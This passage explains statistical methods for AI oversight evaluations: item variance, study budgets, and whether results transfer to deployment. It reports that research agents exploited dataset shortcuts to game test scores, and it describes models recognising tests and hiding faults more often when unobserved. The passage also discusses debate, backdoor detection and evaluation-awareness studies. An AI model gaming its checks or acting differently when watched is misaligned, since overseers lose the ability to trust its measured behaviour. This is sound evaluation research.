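An average with a standard error omits most of what a reader needs to apply a result elsewhere. In this invented example, an evaluator runs one judge model many times on each of 200 questions, 40 from each of five sources, so the result for any question has little noise.

| Source | Average gain from debate (points) | Questions on which debate did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 18 | 11 of 40 |
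| Medicine | 12 | 14 of 40 |
| Physics | 9 | 15 of 40 |
| Programming | 3 | 18 of 40 |
| Statistics | −4 | 22 of 40 |
| All | 7.6 | 80 of 200 |

The gain on these 200 questions is almost exactly 7.6 points. If individual questions within a source differ with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% interval for other questions from the same five sources runs from 3.4 to 11.8. For the average over other sources of the same kind, it runs from −2.9 to 18.1. A company that plans to use debate in one new field should expect a gain between −18 and 33 points. All four statements are correct, but if a paper prints only the second interval, many readers will apply it to their own field.

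The count of reversed questions is informative here because the evaluator measured each question precisely. With few human judges, it would mostly reflect chance. Suppose judges are really right 85% of the time with debate and 75% with consultancy on every question, and eight judges see each one, four per protocol. Debate would still appear to do worse on about 20% of the questions and no better on another 34%. Stimulus plots, described earlier, allow for this. An analyst can also subtract the noise:

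σ²_item ≈ variance of the measured item differences − σ²_residual / (judges per item)

With σ_residual at 0.8 and eight judges per item, the amount to subtract is 0.64/8, or 0.08. If the measured differences have a standard deviation of 0.41, their variance is about 0.17. Subtracting 0.08 leaves about 0.09, so σ_item is about 0.30. If their standard deviation is 0.28, nothing remains after the subtraction, and there is no sign that debate works better on some questions than on others.

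Another useful check is how many items the evaluator would have to remove to reverse the result. Suppose debate produces an average gain of 5 points across 40 questions, including gains of 70 points on each of three questions. Removing those three turns the average into a slight loss. Dropping the most favourable items always lowers an average, so the reversal doesn't automatically make the result wrong, but readers should see the three questions and decide whether they resemble the cases they care about.

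*Autoscoring Anticlimax* recommends reporting results item by item, with a measure of how much they change when others repeat the study. For several items in its data, the study and the way a system was trained mattered more than which AI model did the marking.

Scores depend on the evaluation setup as well as on the items and judges. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian language models on the same benchmark using two reasonable setups, and got largely opposite rankings. The setups differed in details such as whether the model saw the answer options and how the researchers averaged the tasks. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among such sources, to AI ratings of language learners. An oversight evaluator could do the same with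 several judge prompts, since a single prompt can't show how much scores vary from prompt to prompt.

### Planning with a fixed budget

Judd and colleagues advise adding more of whatever varies most or is in shortest supply. If a study has 300 judges and 10 items, and the two vary about equally, adding ten items will help far more than adding ten judges.

Judges tire, so an evaluator often can't ask each one for more verdicts. Giving different judges different questions avoids this limit. The figures below again use the standard deviations of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.8, and every design has 40 judges giving 20 verdicts each.

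| Design | Different questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All judges see the same questions | 20 | 7.7 |
| Four groups of ten judges, with new questions for each group | 80 | 5.0 |
| Every judge has their own questions | 800 | 3.8 |

The last design needs correct answers to 800 questions, which may cost more than the judging. If a new item costs C and a verdict costs c, the best number of verdicts per item is roughly

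√[(σ²_residual / σ²_item) × (C / c)]

Suppose a specialist charges $200 to settle a code change and an engineer's verdict on it costs $25. The formula gives √(7.1 × 8), or between seven and eight verdicts. With $40,000 and 40 engineers, the evaluator could choose among these plans.

| Verdicts per item | Items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 100 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 33 | 6.1 |

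If the claim extends to other codebases, the evaluator must also pay to prepare several of them. Suppose the gain varies across codebases with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each codebase costs $1,200 to prepare. The evaluator could afford three codebases with 30 changes each, or eight with nine each. Even before allowing for differences among engineers, the 95% interval is about ±27 points with three codebases and ±13 with eight, although the second plan includes fewer changes in total.

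These plans need estimates of the standard deviations, which can come from a pilot or from similar published experiments. Judd and colleagues give the example of a study in which 31 people rated the physical attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences among raters accounted for 15% of the variance, differences among faces for 26%, and particular raters' tastes for particular faces for 33%. A pilot with ten items gives only a rough estimate of σ_item, so it is sensible to check whether the plan would still work if the true value were 50% larger.

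### When nobody drew the items from a population

*The generalizability crisis* (2020) extends Clark's complaint to tasks, research sites and anything else researchers intend to generalize over but leave out of their models. It argues that these omissions can greatly inflate false-positive rates and lead researchers to make sweeping claims that have little connection to their statistics.

Adding the missing random effects solves only part of the problem. A random effect represents the items as random draws from a population, but Bean and colleagues found that benchmark developers seldom sample items at random. The model estimates how much the chosen items vary, but it cannot correct for differences between them and the cases developers left out. If debate adds 10 points on the kind of question developers like to write but 2 points in deployment, a thousand more questions of that kind will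 give a narrow interval around 10.

The differences between items may also be systematic instead of random. Suppose debate adds 20 points when a quotation can settle the question and nothing when it can't. A test set with equal numbers of each has an average gain of 10 points and a standard deviation of 10. A random-effects model would treat this as random variation around a typical gain of 10, though no question has that gain. A better analysis would include the availability of a quotation as a fixed factor and report the two gains separately. Someone who knows that quotations can settle a tenth of deployment cases could then calculate an expected gain of 2 points.

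Random effects are useful even when someone chose the items by hand. They describe what would probably happen if the same team wrote another set of questions in the same way, a modest claim that a test with fixed items doesn't support. They also reveal when a result depends on a handful of items. If a gain is too uncertain to extend to similar questions, there is little reason to expect it on unfamiliar ones. The interval is usually too narrow to reflect the uncertainty about performance in deployment, though it could be too wide if the developers deliberately collected extreme cases.

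A mixed model can't make up for missing answers either. Judd and colleagues point out that its estimates are unbiased only if the missing observations are missing at random, an assumption they call "highly dubious". The assumption fails when specialists give up on the hardest code changes.

Sometimes the items should be treated as fixed. If a company tests a technique on every change that its agent made to one program in June and wants to know only how well the technique worked that month, there are no other items to generalize to, and the item term drops out of the variance. If the company uses the June result to predict July, the variance needs to include the item term again.

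## Testing whether success carries over to deployment

Even a narrow interval describes only new items from the same source as the old ones. Researchers have to try a technique on other tasks, models or data to learn whether it works there. Anthropic did this in 2026 with weak-to-strong training methods that AI agents had invented. The methods did well on some new tests and badly on others.

### From a benchmark to production

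In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a strong model (4 billion parameters) on labels from a weak one (half a billion). The agents proposed methods, trained models and shared findings on a forum, and a separate server returned the performance gap recovered (PGR) for each submission. Wen and colleagues built three testbeds, each with two kinds of test items.

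| Testbed | Training data and similar test items | Test items from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: which reply is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Math: is this solution correct? | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding: is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

They made sure a model could not solve the tasks just by recalling its pretraining data. They balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so difficulty alone could not predict the label. They collected programs from several language models to avoid favouring one model's style, and they kept the labels out of the agents' workspaces.

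On the chat data, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit without limit. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting values, kept the one with the best test score and built on it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was in effect a validation set.

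The researchers ran a cleaner test on new tasks, keeping the design of the agents' methods and adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that the best chat method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the best hand-tuned result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse. It relied on the strong model's answers before training, which were much weaker for code.

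Wen and colleagues then tried EM Posterior, a top method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score on held-out chat preferences by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The shorter account calls the method in this trial the most effective one, but the research post identifies it as EM Posterior.

EM Posterior uses Bayes' rule to combine each weak label with the strong model's own preference. Suppose the weak model prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives A only a 20% chance of being better, the combined probability is 37%, and the label changes to B. If the strong model is nearly undecided, at 45%, the combined probability is 66%, and the label stays A. Wen and colleagues found that the strong model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They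 suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they had the model answer "A" or "B" in a single token without reasoning first.

The trial changed the models, the data and the measure at once, so it can't show which change removed the gain. It also doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have performed in production.

### Shortcuts that survived a harder test set

Despite the precautions, the agents found patterns that predicted the labels. On the math data, the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right, so a method could approve any solution that gave that answer. On the coding data, agents grouped programs by the model that had probably written them and found that some groups contained more correct programs than others.

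These dataset flaws let a method score well without using the weak supervisor's labels or the strong model's knowledge of whether a solution is correct. Suppose two models each wrote half the programs, and 80% of one model's programs are correct but only 20% of the other's. The labels are balanced overall and could also be balanced at every difficulty. A method that approves everything from the first model and rejects everything from the second is still right 80% of the time. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 85%, the method's PGR is 0.8.

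Methods that exploited such patterns on math and coding also did well on test items from other sources. Those items presumably shared the patterns, since a model's style is still recognizable on harder programming problems. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the tests, and the agents did their main search on the chat data, which was less prone to shortcuts. A method developed on chat data could still pick up a shortcut when trained on math. An evaluator could check the 0.94 result by scoring the method separately on problems where the most frequent answer is wrong.

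### Methods that did transfer

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported better results on a different task. Agents trained small models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, including deceiving users and flattering them. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on these benchmarks, so it scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden.

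The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The chosen methods also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and tests another in conversation. Chen and colleagues chose which method to audit using the hidden benchmark, so they treat Petri as the real test.

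The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes, and optimized for a single benchmark. Its method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden benchmark. On two others, it widened the gap by 12% and closed 2% of it. An evaluator with only the hidden benchmark would have concluded that the method transferred well. Three larger teams each optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no average change on the benchmarks they had not used.

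Choosing the highest-scoring of many methods also inflates that method's score. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. In the two failures that Chen and colleagues examined more closely, the top method did little better under Petri than a mid-ranked method. For deception, where lower scores are safer, the top method scored 5.7, the mid-ranked one 5.4 and the untrained model 7.5.

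The chosen methods also lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers' safeguard allowed these drops because it rejected only statistically clear losses, and 200 test items were too few to make the drops clear.

The two projects' findings are compatible. Benchmarks can measure deception or flattery directly, and Chen and colleagues required each hidden benchmark to involve the same kind of failure as the ones the agents optimized. Weak-to-strong training, by contrast, has to recover knowledge through faulty labels, and the production data lacked a signal that EM Posterior needed. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

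### Four checks before relying on a result

#### Rebuild the dataset by the same recipe

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, although their ranking hardly changed. It seemed that some of the progress from years of work on the original test set had not carried over, or that the classifiers were sensitive to tiny differences between datasets.

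Logan Engstrom and colleagues found another explanation for the drop in accuracy in 2020. Recht's team had asked workers whether each photograph showed the labelled object, then chosen new photographs with the same rate of agreement as the old ones. But a rate based on about ten workers is noisy, and the new candidates were harder on average. Suppose 90% of people recognize the object in an easy photograph and 60% in a hard one, and a team keeps photographs on which exactly eight of ten workers agree. If 80% of the old candidates are easy, 86% of the old photographs it keeps will be easy. If only 40% of the new candidates are easy, 52% of those it keeps will be easy. A classifier that is right on 90% of easy photographs and 60% of hard ones will then score 86% on the old set and 75% on the new, even though the two sets have the same measured rate of agreement. Correcting for this effect reduced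 the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

An evaluator who matches code changes by how many unaided reviewers misjudged them could make the same mistake. The evaluator would detect it by measuring the difficulty of the selected changes again with new reviewers.

Rebuilding the evaluation set by the same procedure tests whether a result depended on the particular items or on repeated tuning to them, but it can't reveal a flaw in the procedure. If the new coding set again takes programs from models of unequal ability, knowing which model wrote a program will again help predict its label.

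#### Train a classifier to tell test items from deployment items

The evaluator mixes equal numbers of test items and deployment cases, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its AUROC on the rest. This takes little effort because nobody needs to know the correct answers to the deployment cases. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no usable difference.

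If the classifier finds a difference between test items and deployment items, the evaluator can use its output to reweight the test items. Each item gets a weight of c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the item came from deployment. An item with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with c = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. Reweighting can't supply kinds of cases that the test set lacks.

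A high AUROC may reflect a difference that has no effect on the judge. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote the AI's side of coding conversations and then rated one another's transcripts as tests or real use. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings, and rewriting up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect. Comparing test and deployment items produced by the same model is therefore safer.

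A low AUROC can also be misleading. Suppose each error occupies one line of a long program, but the errors are obvious in the test set and subtle in deployment. A classifier that responds to length, topic and style will not distinguish the two sets, even though reviewers do much worse in deployment.

#### Change one suspect property at a time

Elasky and colleagues did this with the judge in their debate experiment on programming problems. They kept all the transcripts and replaced a 35-billion-parameter judge with a 122-billion-parameter one, the same size as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points of macro-F1, because consultancy improved from 0.692 to 0.805 while debate scored about the same (0.833 and 0.837). Nothing else changed, so the comparison is easy to interpret. An evaluator could vary the balance of true and false examples in the same way, as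 Canavan and colleagues did.

The method only covers properties that somebody suspects, and properties can interact. Suppose debate gains 12 points in the original test, and the gain falls to 10 if judges can see the whole text or if they judge one answer instead of choosing between two, with either change made alone. Adding the losses predicts a gain of 8 when both change. But if either original condition was enough for debate to help, the gain could almost vanish when both change. Testing five properties one at a time takes six versions of the dataset, including the original, while testing every combination takes 32.

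#### Run a small trial on real cases

Deployment cases with expensive expert labels give the most direct evidence of whether success carries over. They should be a random sample, and nobody should have tuned the technique on them. Suppose accuracy is 90% on a benchmark, and judges are right on 42 of 50 deployment cases, or 84%. The 95% interval for deployment accuracy runs from about 71% to 92%, so the trial rules out a drop to 60% but doesn't show whether accuracy dropped.

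A trial this small will also miss rare failures, and it leaves out any cases the experts can't settle. If it fails, as the EM Posterior trial did, a further experiment is needed to find out why. A good approach is to fix obvious problems using the less demanding checks first, and save the real cases for the final version.

### When models recognize a test

An unrealistic item may also reveal to a model that it is being tested, and the model may then behave differently, which the checks so far do not account for. It might avoid deception because it expects scrutiny, or take more risks because it expects no real consequences. Such changes in behavior affect which errors judges have to find when they use an oversight technique.

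Suppose an agent hides a fault in 1% of changes when it believes it is being tested and in 10% otherwise. If it recognizes 90% of test items, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. If it mistakes 5% of deployment cases for tests, the deployment rate is about 9.6%. The faults in the test may also be cruder than those the agent hides when it expects no scrutiny.

Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in several ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also used monitors to search the original model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and, more broadly, for thoughts about how someone would oversee or grade it.

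| Source of the items | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

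The separate copy often relied on obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

Models from several companies can distinguish tests from real use. Twelve models that Li and colleagues tested did so with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it examined, a linear probe on internal activations could separate test prompts from real-use prompts with AUROCs above 0.7.

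A model may be able to recognize tests without using that ability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore separates prompted recognition, when researchers ask the model about being tested, from unprompted recognition, when the model brings it up itself. But OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that test recognition had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Models' unprompted remarks about being tested are a poor measure of trends in how often they recognize tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher reported that the rate of these remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one model during reinforcement learning. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research later found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests or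 mentioned them less often.

### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI proposed a way around this problem in a December 2025 post, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. Williams and colleagues' forecasts use this approach, in which a new model answers real messages. Real requests remove most of the signs of a test, and the simulated deployment in the table has recognition rates close to those for real traffic.

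The largest forecasting errors came from the imperfect working environment. Williams and colleagues showed this by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations. This removed any difference in what users had asked, but those errors remained. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

A coding agent's environment is harder to reproduce because the agent reads files, runs commands and contacts other services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

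They then showed a GPT-5.4-based classifier a real and a simulated ending to the same session. When the simulator had none of these aids, the classifier mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. When the simulator had all of them, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the classifier against each other, so a different classifier might still tell the endings apart.

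Outside evaluators can use public conversations, but with less accuracy. Forecasts from the public WildChat data were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When two models differed in how often they misbehaved, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which one misbehaved less 63.9% of the time.

To test an oversight technique this way, an evaluator would have judges review the regenerated replies and pay experts to label a random sample of them, because real conversations don't come with correct answers. Real conversations also contain only requests that people already make. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that some dangerous behaviour can occur only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't give to models yet. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic its details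 are.

### Extrapolating to stronger models

Evaluation items cannot include outputs from models that do not exist yet. Researchers can instead measure how oversight changes as the overseen model gets stronger relative to its overseer, and extrapolate the trend.

Joshua Engels and colleagues did this in 2025 with games between an overseer and a stronger opponent. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If D is the overseer's rating minus its opponent's, the chance that the overseer wins is

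P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An overseer rated 400 points lower therefore wins about 9% of the time. But general capability may matter more in some games than in others. Engels and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each game, in which a player's rating stays flat while the player is too weak to play properly, then rises linearly with its general capability, and levels off once extra capability no longer helps.

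They then calculated how well oversight could work in a chain where each model oversees a somewhat stronger one. For a gap of 400 points in general capability, the chance of success was about 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia (a game of hidden roles), 10% for detecting backdoors in code and 9% for a wargame. These rates fell further for stronger systems. Debate did best, but it still failed about half the time, which is too often for controlling a dangerous system.

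Such a forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose oversight succeeds 80%, 69% and 56% of the time at gaps of 0, 100 and 200 points. An Elo curve through these results predicts 28% at a gap of 400. But if the stronger model reaches its upper plateau at 200, success stays at 56%. Both curves fit the data equally well, and more items at the same three gaps wouldn't help to choose between them.

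The forecast also depends on the items and the behaviour staying comparable. A stronger model may make kinds of errors that no current model makes, recognize more tests, or be better at deception than expected from its general rating. A single rating can't represent all these changes.

An evaluator should extrapolate the success rate itself as well as the lead over a baseline. When Elasky and colleagues used a stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy shrank, but in the pairing with their weakest judge, debate gave no gain. The first result alone might suggest that debate becomes more useful as judges fall further behind, but the second doesn't fit that trend.

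One useful test is to fit the trend without the strongest available models, record a prediction for those models, and then measure the error. A small error supports extrapolating slightly beyond today's models, but gives much weaker support for extrapolating far beyond them.

### A reporting checklist

The middle column applies the checklist to Elasky and colleagues' study, which is more thorough than most. The last column lists what a company would still need before using the result to predict how debate will perform in its own deployment.

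| What to report | Elasky and colleagues | Still needed for a deployment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Single-turn tasks that software can grade; they only hypothesize that the result extends to open-ended work | A definition of the real outputs, judges and period |
| Source of items | 1,000 problems from CodeContests+ and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, chosen as the hardest suitable datasets | A random sample of real requests |
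| Exclusions | 24 programming problems that timed out; under 5% of any dataset lost to technical failures | Bounds that allow for the missing items |
| Correct answers | Hidden tests for programs, including ones that a language model wrote; exact match for puzzles | Expert review of a random sample |
| Judge's task | Accept or reject one solution after seeing the problem, the solution and the arguments | The time, tools and context of real reviewers |
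| Base rate | Stronger models solved 60% to 74% of tasks when working alone | Results recalculated for the real share of faulty outputs |
| Leakage and shortcuts | The programming problems come from public contests | Tests for memorization and for clues to the label |
| Baselines | Open consultancy and a judge who sees only the solution; a second consultant did not close the gap on code | The company's current review process |
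| Uncertainty | Intervals from resampling tasks; the largest gain was 15.7 points, with an interval from 6 to 26 | Several datasets for each kind of task |
| Null results | The two pairings without a gain could reliably reveal only gains above about 3 to 5 points | More items, if a smaller gain would matter |
| Sensitivity | In one pairing, a simpler prompt cut the lead from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and a stronger judge cut it to 3.3 | The prompt and judge the company will use |
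| Test recognition | Contest problems and grid puzzles look like tests | A comparison on regenerated real conversations |
| Carry-over | Two kinds of task and five pairings of models, with no open-ended work | A small trial on real cases with expert labels |
| Supported claim | Debate improved verdicts on these tasks in three of five pairings | An expected success rate for one deployment, with its uncertainty |
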